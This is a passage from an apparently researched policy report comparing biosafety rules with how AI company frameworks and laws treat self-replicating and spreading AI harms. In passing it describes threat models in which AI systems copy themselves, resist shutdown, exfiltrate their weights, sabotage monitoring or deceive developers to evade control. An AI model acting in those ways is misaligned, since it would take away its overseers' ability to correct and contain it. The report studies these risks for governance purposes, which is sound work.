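On present evidence, "viral persuasion" is mostly a bounded harm. AI is very good at changing minds in single conversations, but the people it persuades are much less effective than the chatbot at persuading others. Ordinary online posts do spread from person to person, usually with an R far below 1, but a few can reach a great many people, so the total harm may be hard to predict.

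Corrections can reduce the harm in both cases. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, after a conversation correcting the AI's false claims, participants believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately and reached every participant, which would be hard to arrange after a story had spread across several platforms.

Self-replicating prompts belong in the same category as computer worms, because they can make AI systems produce and send further copies without persuading anyone. Personas that users or agents pass on could belong there too, but the evidence that they keep spreading is much weaker.

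To reduce the uncertainty about how AI-written messages spread among people, researchers could let participants in a closed network pass harmless ones to one another and count how many new people each recipient reaches over several rounds of sharing. Giving some participants access to a chatbot and others only its text would show whether the spread depends on the AI remaining in the conversation.

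## Are rules in biology stricter for organisms that spread?

Laboratories handle both toxins, which harm only the people exposed to them, and viruses, which one infected worker could carry out of the building and pass to millions. Biosafety rules have reflected this difference for decades, but they are rarely stricter because of spread alone. The broadest US policy built around pandemic spread never took effect.

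### Risk groups

Microbiologists sort microbes into four risk groups to help decide how carefully a laboratory must handle them. The 2004 edition of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* defines the groups by the danger to an infected person and to the community. Microbes in groups 3 and 4 usually cause serious disease. Group 3 microbes don't ordinarily pass from person to person, and effective treatments exist, whereas group 4 microbes spread readily and usually have no effective treatment.

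WHO left each country to draw up its own list. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, publishes one that includes these examples.

| Risk group | Danger to the individual | Danger to the community | Example | How the example spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | None or low | *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium | Causes no disease in healthy adults |
| 2 | Moderate | Low | Measles virus | Very easily through the air, but a vaccine prevents it |
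| 3 | High | Low | Tuberculosis bacterium | Through the air, usually slowly |
| 4 | High | High | Ebola virus | Through contact with body fluids |

Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, so "low" community risk makes sense only where most people are immune. If one case would infect 15 people in a population with no immunity, it would infect an average of 0.75 people when 95% are immune and 1.5 when 90% are. The WHO manual allows for this by telling countries to consider local immunity, crowding and sanitation when they classify a microbe.

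Other placements fit the labels less well. The 1918 influenza virus is in group 3, although it caused one of the deadliest pandemics in history. Hendra virus is in group 4, but every person known to have had it caught it from a horse. This is because NIH's main definition of the groups is based on how serious the disease is in a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The definition doesn't mention spread, and community risk appears only in a summary table.

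The risk group is only a starting point for setting a laboratory's safety level, which also depends on what the researchers plan to do. Spread matters more at this stage. NIH recommends stricter containment for dengue virus when researchers study its transmission in animals, and has additional guidance for strains of H5N1 bird flu that can spread between mammals.

Fixed risk groups have since become less important. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* favours assessing risk case by case. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) invited views on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified microbes.

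### From ferrets to pandemic potential

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that the new viruses might be both deadly to people and able to spread easily among them.

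A US advisory board recommended in December 2011 that journals withhold the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments the next month, and the pause lasted about a year. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and the journals published both.

That month, the US government also issued a policy requiring review of seven kinds of experiment on 15 microbes and toxins. The list was not limited to agents that spread, and included anthrax and botulinum toxin as well as the 1918 influenza virus.

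The government took a narrower approach in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH later allowed roughly half of them to continue.

A new review system replaced the pause in December 2017. It covered experiments expected to create or enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", which had to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible, able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. Requiring only virulence or only transmissibility would have covered far too many pathogens. Cold viruses spread easily and rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but neither is likely to cause a pandemic that kills millions.

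The word "highly" then became a problem because a virus that kills only 1% of the people it infects could still kill millions if it spread widely enough. In 2023, government advisers recommended that the definition also cover moderately dangerous pathogens. The 2024 policy followed this advice on severity, covering pathogens likely to cause moderate or severe disease or death, but still required that they could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people.

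The 2024 policy divided risky experiments into two categories. Both needed approval from the researchers' institution and the agency funding them. Experiments that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential also needed review by a federal department, so the ability to spread was a condition for the strictest review.

Institutions had prepared to start following the policy on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

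### The 2026 policy

The replacement finally came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences".

An experiment could fall under the ban without creating anything contagious, because greater transmissibility is only one of the seven outcomes. Others include making a microbe more harmful, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy also covers toxins, which can't spread, and its examples of serious consequences include agricultural trade losses as well as uncontrolled spread.

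The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main changes are that they now apply to any harmful microbe or toxin, not just a list of 15, and that the government refuses funding where it once required review. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The new policy also moves away from giving pandemic spread its own category.

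Research that might meet the definition needs clearance from a new independent board before it can receive federal money. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition, the researchers must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

Agencies had until mid-November to publish detailed instructions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with notices up to November 16, 2026, still described previously identified projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

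### Gene drives

Gene drives are the clearest case of rules being stricter because something spreads. A gene carried on only one of a parent's two copies of a chromosome normally has a 50% chance of passing to each offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, so the gene can become more common even if it doesn't help the organism survive.

Suppose each animal in a stable population leaves two surviving offspring on average. A rare ordinary gene passes to one of them on average, so the number of carriers stays about the same. A gene drive that passes to 95% of offspring produces 1.9 new carriers per carrier. Even if carriers had 40% fewer offspring, each would produce 1.14 new carriers, so the drive could still spread. The number of new carriers per carrier is much like R, but each generation takes as long as the organism needs to breed.

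In 2024, NIH added containment and risk-assessment requirements for research on organisms with gene drives. Baker's yeast is harmless enough that NIH's guidelines exempt most genetic experiments on it, but experiments that give the yeast a gene drive are no longer exempt.

NIH also suggests that laboratories consider stricter containment at first and relax it once they have enough safety data. Its list of things to assess includes whether an organism could spread or persist in local populations, and whether researchers might create a gene drive by accident.

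Rules for releasing these organisms are less settled. In 2018, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to consider releases only after assessing the risks case by case and putting measures in place to manage them. The agreement also covers small experimental releases, which makes sense because the size of a release may be a poor guide to how far the gene will spread. The United States is not a member of the convention.

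### Self-spreading vaccines

Some researchers want to use contagious vaccines to protect wild animals that are hard to catch and inject. They hope to stop diseases such as Lassa fever in animals before they spread to people. Around 2000, Spanish researchers tested a contagious vaccine for rabbits on a small island. About half of the rabbits that were not vaccinated directly developed antibodies, but the vaccine was never widely used.

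In 2022, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues argued in *Science* that research on self-spreading vaccines was eroding a long-standing norm against releasing viruses designed to spread. They worried that a released virus could mutate, infect other species or cross into countries that had not agreed to it. Supporters replied that regulators should compare these risks with those of the diseases the vaccines target, and that researchers could design the vaccines to spread only weakly.

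A weakly spreading vaccine would help a great deal if its spread stayed weak. At an R of 0.5, each directly vaccinated animal would lead to an average of two immune animals, including itself, before the vaccine died out. But evolution favours versions that spread better, so the vaccine's R might rise after release.

The oral polio vaccine provides evidence both for and against stricter rules for organisms that spread. It contains a weakened live virus that can pass to other people and protect them. In places with low vaccination rates, the virus has sometimes circulated long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. Such strains paralysed more than 1,000 people in 2020, although the vaccine has prevented far more cases than it has caused.

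This dispute has not produced special rules for self-spreading vaccines. Developers mostly face the existing rules for vaccines and genetically modified organisms, along with objections from scientists who think those rules are inadequate.

### Predicting which pathogens will spread

A rule based on transmissibility requires someone to judge how transmissible an organism will be before the experiment, usually without any human data. Spread among ferrets or other mammals is relevant evidence, but it doesn't prove that a virus would spread between people. H5N1 spread through many US dairy herds in 2024, and dozens of people caught it from animals, but it did not begin spreading steadily from person to person that year.

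NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". For a microbe built with genetic material from several sources, it advises assuming at first that each piece will work as it did in its original host. It also warns that the combination may be more dangerous than any of its parts. This approach is cautious, but it doesn't estimate R.

The 2026 policy leaves similar room for judgement. Under it, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy doesn't attach a number to either phrase. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported tighter controls, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

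Estimating the risk has not settled these arguments either. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus in one high-security laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was many orders of magnitude lower. They disagreed about how often workers become infected and how much Fouchier's safety measures reduced that risk.

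### Delayed research

The rules have also delayed research that seems unlikely to cause a pandemic. 虎嗅网 reports that of 40 projects paused since 2025, about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. Some of the other projects were about antibodies. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

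The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Supporters of strict rules answer that researchers can resume a delayed experiment but cannot reverse a pandemic, and that they could often answer the same questions with safer experiments. The 2026 policy also lets researchers develop medical countermeasures and allows a 30-day review for urgent work.

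These are good arguments for a short pause on a small number of experiments that could create a pandemic virus, but they are much weaker for the tuberculosis projects. A definition closer to the 2024 one would probably have kept many of those projects out of the strictest category, which means that much of this delay comes from extending the rules beyond pandemic spread.

### What carries over to software

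The combination of spread and severity carries over well from biology to computer security. The Slammer worm spread extremely fast but did little to each machine, while a break-in at a single hospital can do serious harm without spreading. A rule based only on spread would always treat the worm as worse. Patches slow a worm much as vaccination slows measles, but only if enough people install them.

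NIH's approach to gene drives could also work for software. A developer could apply stricter isolation to any test in which an AI agent might copy itself, even if the agent is otherwise harmless, and relax it as evidence accumulates. Developers could also easily adopt a similar rule for reporting incidents. NIH's draft biosafety policy (2026) would require institutions to report any release with "potential for community risk", even if no one has fallen ill.

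In one respect, software should be easier to regulate. Researchers can't ethically release a dangerous virus among people to measure its R, but they can release a worm on an isolated copy of a company network and repeat the test many times, as the Toronto team did. The result depends on how realistic the network and its defences are, but it is still more direct evidence than ferret experiments provide about how a virus spreads among people.

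Containment is much harder to carry over to AI. A virus sample stays in a building unless someone removes it or becomes infected, whereas a developer can publish a model's weights worldwide in an afternoon. But software defenders can sometimes repair millions of machines with one update, which has no equivalent for people infected with a virus.

Designing a microbe and making it are also separate steps in biology. The 2026 policy mostly exempts purely computational research, even when it produces designs for new microbes, and applies once someone proposes to make one in a laboratory. With a computer worm, the finished code is what spreads, so regulators would have to act earlier, when a model can help write the code or an agent can run it.

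A biosafety rule can stop one experiment and leave the rest of the laboratory open, but withholding a general-purpose AI model would affect far more legitimate work, including teaching, medicine and ordinary programming. A rule for AI models would therefore need a narrower definition of dangerous spread than the 2026 policy uses, or safeguards that block the dangerous use without withholding the whole model.

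US biosafety policy also relies heavily on federal funding for enforcement. Institutions that take the money must follow the rules, but the 2026 policy only encourages others to do so. Most leading AI developers rely on private investment, so a government would have little control over them by threatening to withhold research grants.

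## How do AI companies and laws treat replication now?

AI companies wrote the first rules on replication, since research grants give governments little influence over AI developers. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework in which a model's ability to copy itself could trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since removed that trigger, and OpenAI has moved replication to a list of capabilities it is still studying.

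### Anthropic

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and placed its then-current models in ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". For replication, the company set the threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks.

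If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to pause training until its security made theft of the weights by criminals or terrorists unlikely. Anthropic did not expect an ASL-3 model to escape by itself, because such a model probably couldn't get past even simple security or survive long in the real world. It was more worried that someone would steal the model and misuse it. It also saw a small risk that later improvements would let a stolen model survive and spread.

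Anthropic offered only an early guess about what AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) would cover. It said the level might include a model that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely outside the laboratory.

Replication was therefore a trigger in its own right, even without evidence that the copies would do any particular damage. The AI Security Institute's later replication tests used different tasks from Anthropic's, so they don't show whether any model would have crossed Anthropic's original threshold.

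Anthropic dropped replication as a threshold in two steps, 16 months apart, so accounts of when it did so disagree. In October 2024, it replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which remained in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company described these as possible "precursors to full autonomous replication or automated AI R&D".

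Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing, and Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place by then. But it no longer promised to pause if it missed that goal.

Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3. This judgement concerned early signs of replication, and the company still worried about models that could earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in operations that would be hard to shut down.

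Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public record of changes to the policy that it replaced the original "placeholder" tasks before updating the policy to match. It thought the new tests gave stronger assurance.

General software skill is a reasonable proxy for replication in some cases, since routine installation work held back the earlier Claude models in Palisade's experiments. But a small model like the one in the Toronto worm could fail the two-to-eight-hour tasks and still spread with help from the software around it.

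On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then removed the checkpoint. This version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for rewriting the policy: capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. None of these is specific to replication, which Anthropic didn't mention in the announcement. The checkpoint may have become mostly redundant, since the company had already activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025.

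Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026, and none brought replication back. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the word "replication" appears only in the list of past changes. The policy also has no threshold for hacking or persuasion. In 2025, Anthropic put cyber operations, including the development of "complex malware", under continuing assessment, and said in a footnote that it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it.

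Spread still matters indirectly in the newest version. The higher of the two weapons thresholds covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. This standard is based on size, but a contagious pathogen could meet it far more easily than a poison could. The sabotage threshold depends on whether an AI system could "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold for automated research is meant to identify the point where AI progress starts to feed on itself, which is also a feedback loop but doesn't require anything to make copies.

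Anthropic leaves replication out of the policy but addresses related risks elsewhere. A separate document that it published to comply with California law covers cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control. Its June proposal for federal legislation (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to test for loss of control and offensive cyber operations. But a company can test for loss of control without setting a level of replication at which it has to stop.

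### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy". A model that could survive and replicate outside the company's control with little human instruction would have reached Critical, the highest risk level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. Self-improvement remained a Tracked Category, for which the company sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. Autonomous replication and the ability to carry out long tasks without direction became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The company said its account of how these abilities would lead to harm was not yet mature enough.

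OpenAI's category for replication covers a model's ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources", and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, whether or not somebody told it to. The definition excludes anything that relies on an ability OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking, so a model that replicated by breaking into other people's machines, as Palisade's agents did, would mostly fall under cybersecurity. If a model showed the abilities in the definition, the listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category, which would need its own thresholds and safeguards.

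Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, criticised this approach in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks a company that defends only against threats it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially on replication. His criticism also applies to the framework's requirement that a tracked risk be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and that its harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI defines that phrase as severe harm that people feel immediately, or that becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

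This condition is the closest OpenAI's framework comes to a general test for self-propagating harm, but it depends on whether anyone has time to respond. An explosion meets it without spreading. Slammer would probably have met it too if it had carried a destructive payload, because it left defenders no time to react. A slow replicator of the kind Anthropic's researchers describe, which might take days to double, would meet it only if nobody could remove it. So the framework could exclude something that spreads for months while defenders still have a realistic chance of stopping it, which seems sensible as long as someone notices it early.

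Spread appears more directly in the biology thresholds. A model reaches the High level if it helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It can reach Critical by helping an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous agents on a list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI describes these agents as combining "high mortality, ease of transmission" and warns of millions of deaths. Ease of transmission is therefore one factor that makes a threat worse, but it can't be a strict condition, because the CDC's list includes anthrax and botulinum toxin, which don't pass between people as smallpox does.

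The cybersecurity thresholds don't mention self-copying. The High threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, and the Critical threshold includes those that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. These abilities overlap heavily with those needed to build a major worm, including the "elite exploits" that the Centre for the Governance of AI identified as the main bottleneck. They would also make separate break-ins easier, and the thresholds don't distinguish between the two uses.

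In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at this level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at this point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had already begun rewriting the framework by August. OpenAI has therefore applied stricter treatment to the abilities that matter for worms, through a cybersecurity threshold, but not to replication itself.

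OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version includes it in neither list. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz objected strongly because he had considered persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, and other companies' frameworks lacked it. OpenAI's measures may suit a harm that mostly ends with each conversation, since the company can close an account or correct a model. They would be less useful against a message that readers had begun passing on outside ChatGPT.

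### Google DeepMind

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an explicit replication threshold. A model would reach it if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. This was closer to METR's demanding idea of replication than to the Fudan experiments, because the model had to pay for the hardware its copies ran on.

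Version 3.0, from September 2025, which is the version METR lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has no such threshold. For loss of control, it focuses on a model's reasoning and stealth, because a model might understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model could do this by copying itself to another company's servers, but it could also do it without leaving Google's computers, for instance by sabotaging the monitoring software.

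A model crosses the hacking threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. A careful estimate of that harm would account for spread, because an attack that might become a worm would do more expected harm than one that can't. But the framework doesn't require anyone to estimate R or check whether an attack can copy itself.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in the same version, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches this threshold if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings during their interactions with it, enough to cause severe additional harm. Like most of the persuasion experiments, this measures the effect on the person in the conversation. It doesn't measure whether that person convinces anyone else, except perhaps as part of the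 total harm.

### Red lines and voluntary commitments

Scientists and governments have made broader statements about replication, most short and none binding. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

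This is the strictest rule, because it applies to the ability to copy and sets no minimum amount of harm. It is also hard to apply. Palisade's researchers approved their chain of copies with a single instruction but gave no further help. If the rule forbids any system that could do the same without approval, people have already broken it with models that anyone can download. If it forbids only unapproved copying, a test of ability can't establish whether a model complies, because the rule is then about what systems do.

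Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, so none had to set one for replication. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went a little further in a separate statement. They recognised that severe risks could come from models evading human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission, but they didn't say how much replication would be intolerable.

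The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent supporters asked governments to agree internationally on red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments. Its organisers give self-replication as one example, but they also include dangers that don't involve spreading, such as using AI to control nuclear weapons, so a danger doesn't have to spread to qualify.

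### The European Union

The EU's AI Act includes propagation in its definition of "systemic risk". The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the European market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the company that develops a model to the businesses that build products with it and the people who use them.

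Propagation across the value chain is a broader idea than self-propagation. Suppose a flaw in a model causes it to give dangerous medical advice, and 500 companies build the model into their products. The flaw has propagated across the value chain, but each company chose to install the model and no copy produced another. The original developer may be able to correct every product at once. The Act's definition would also cover a worm that did enough damage, so it groups bounded and self-propagating harms together.

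The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide how courts and officials read it, include models making copies of themselves, or "self-replicating", among the risks that deserve attention. However, a model comes under the strictest rules mainly because of its general capability. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Small models, including the ones that copied themselves in the Fudan and Palisade experiments, are well below this threshold.

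The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is much more specific. It requires them to assess four risks in every case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists these as offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code includes self-replication as one of the ways people might lose control of a model, and again in a list of capabilities that developers should consider when looking for other risks.

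The Code also describes features that contribute to a risk being systemic. The risk may develop faster than people can contain it, trigger a cascade of other risks, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. A small number of people or events may also be able to cause very large-scale harm. A fast, destructive worm such as NotPetya would have most or all of these features.

Unlike the scheme of Taleb and colleagues, the Code doesn't require a harm to be both spreading and irreversible, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each feature. Two developers could agree that a risk is fast and irreversible and still choose different safeguards, because they set their own levels of acceptable risk.

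### California, New York and the "single incident"

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic have both written separate documents to comply. The law defines catastrophic risk by size, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

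That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets a limit of $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it doesn't specify whether a worm with a million victims is one incident or a million. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $10 billion in total, which is ten times the limit if the whole outbreak counts as one incident. If each infection counts separately, even NotPetya falls far short, at about $17,000 per infection.

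The second reading is much more convincing. Russia released NotPetya as a single operation, and all the damage came from that release. Counting each infection separately would also be absurd for biological weapons, because an engineered virus could then kill a million people without ever counting as a catastrophe under a law plainly written with such weapons in mind.

On that reading, the phrase is a rough test of spread. Reported losses from AI-related scams in the United States came to $893 million in 2025 and could easily pass $1 billion in a later year. Even then, they wouldn't count as a catastrophic incident, because they would come from thousands of separate deceptions. A worm that caused the same losses would qualify, because all of them would result from one release. SB 53 therefore treats some self-propagating harms more strictly than bounded harms of the same total size, even though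 it never mentions propagation. A large explosion would also count as one incident, so the phrase doesn't single out harms that copy themselves.

Incidents are harder to count when a worm returns. Code Red stopped on schedule in July 2001 and started again on August 1. The criminals behind Shai-Hulud, or somebody imitating them, released a new version two months after the first. A court could treat each case as one incident with a common cause or as two with separate damage, and the answer would matter if each outbreak caused $600 million in losses. Deciding what counts as one incident would be even harder for an online falsehood that thousands of people chose to repost.

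Other parts of the definition may matter more for worms. Expert help from the model is enough for weapons, including a contagious virus, but for cyberattacks the model itself has to act without meaningful human oversight. An AI worm that chose its own targets would probably meet that condition. An ordinary worm that a person wrote with a chatbot and then released might not, even if it did as much damage as NotPetya. It is also unclear how much of a worm's damage would count as property damage, since most of NotPetya's measured cost was business lost by the victims' customers.

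New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt yet. It defined critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act will therefore probably raise much the same questions about worms as California's, although developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

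### Waiting for confirmed harm

These deadlines are long for anything that spreads. Anthropic's researchers estimated times that imply a replicator on cheap devices could double every one to six days if every attempt succeeded. At those rates, it could grow about 6- to 33,000-fold in 15 days, or about 1.4- to 8-fold in 72 hours. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but a replicator that had so far only stolen computing time wouldn't obviously qualify. No reporting deadline could make a difference against a worm as fast as Slammer.

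Gomez and colleagues argue that under both SB 53 and the AI Act, reporting deadlines usually start only once harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer may know about the theft at once, but the harm happens on somebody else's computers, perhaps months later, and the developer may never learn of it. The thief could make any number of copies before the harm occurs.

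SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Such an incident is reportable even if no one is injured.

Gomez and colleagues propose a rule borrowed from public health. The World Health Organization's members must report a single case of smallpox, or of a new influenza strain in people, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Under the proposed rule, developers would immediately escalate any case in which a model gives real help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights are stolen or escape, or control over it is lost. They argue that this kind of rule makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and its effects. NIH's draft reporting rule for laboratories follows the same reasoning.

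They tested eight criteria, including this rule, on ten cases. Five cases reached the highest level of escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three led to no international response. The criteria worked well for separate, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude.

The exercise is weaker evidence about weight theft than about other incidents. None of the ten cases involved stolen weights, so the claim that existing laws would catch a theft too late comes from reading those laws, not from the test. The team also used its own judgement to apply its own criteria, and acknowledges that others might have classified some cases differently. Still, the argument about theft doesn't need much testing, because a law that requires an injury doesn't cover a theft that hasn't injured anyone yet.

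The argument is less persuasive for developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice. The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples include exfiltration of a model's weights, even by the model itself. This comes close to the early trigger that Gomez and colleagues want. At the doubling times above, a replicator could still grow up to 32-fold in five days.

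Spread plays a limited part in their own criteria. They consider whether an incident crosses borders and whether containing it would take international cooperation. They treat the speed of spread as relevant to urgency, but don't think it is enough to determine whether to escalate. A fast worm that stayed within one country might therefore be classified below a slower one that crossed a border, even if both did severe damage.

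Gomez and colleagues were more concerned about bounded harms that build up. In one case, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real people without consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image came from a separate use, and none copied itself. A law that assesses each incident separately could miss all of them. Gomez and colleagues point to European financial rules, which require banks to add together computer failures with the same root cause, and recommend a similar rule for AI. Such a rule would clearly treat a worm's victims as part of one incident. It would also remove much of the difference in SB 53 between a worm and a wave of separate misuse, because the separate misuses could also be grouped together.

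The table compares the main rules by the part that spread or replication plays in each of them.

| Rule or statement | Part played by spread | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Trigger | Early signs of replication required stronger security |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Early warning | A checkpoint led to more testing |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None | Thresholds depend on size, sabotage and automated research |
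| OpenAI (2025) | Aggravating factor | Ease of transmission makes a biological threat worse, and replication is only under study |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | None | The first version had a replication threshold |
| Beijing statement (2024) | Trigger | No system should be able to copy itself without human approval and assistance |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | None | Companies choose their own thresholds |
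| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Possible trigger | Self-replication is an example, and governments would choose |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Aggravating factor | Speed, cascades and irreversibility add to a risk, and self-replication is a possible source of it |
| California's SB 53 | None directly | A worm's victims probably count together as a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | None directly | Probably the same as in California |

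## Why might capabilities that spread need a stricter threshold?

Anthropic dropped its replication threshold partly because early signs of replication did not seem dangerous enough to justify it. But the case for a stricter threshold depends on whether mistakes about capabilities that spread are harder to limit or undo than other mistakes, not on whether today's models are dangerous.

A developer or government that accepts this case can lower the threshold, so that strict safeguards apply to less capable models. Alternatively, it can keep the threshold but require stronger safeguards for models that cross it, or leave both unchanged and prepare to respond faster when a harm starts to spread. Lowering the threshold needs the strongest justification, because it restricts models that may never be able to do serious harm.

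### When one success is enough

Most safeguards against misuse reduce the number of harmful uses. If they stop 99% of scams, they prevent roughly 99% of the losses. But a single successful attempt may be enough to start an outbreak, so a safeguard that stopped 99% of 1,000 attempts would let 10 through and could still leave a large outbreak likely.

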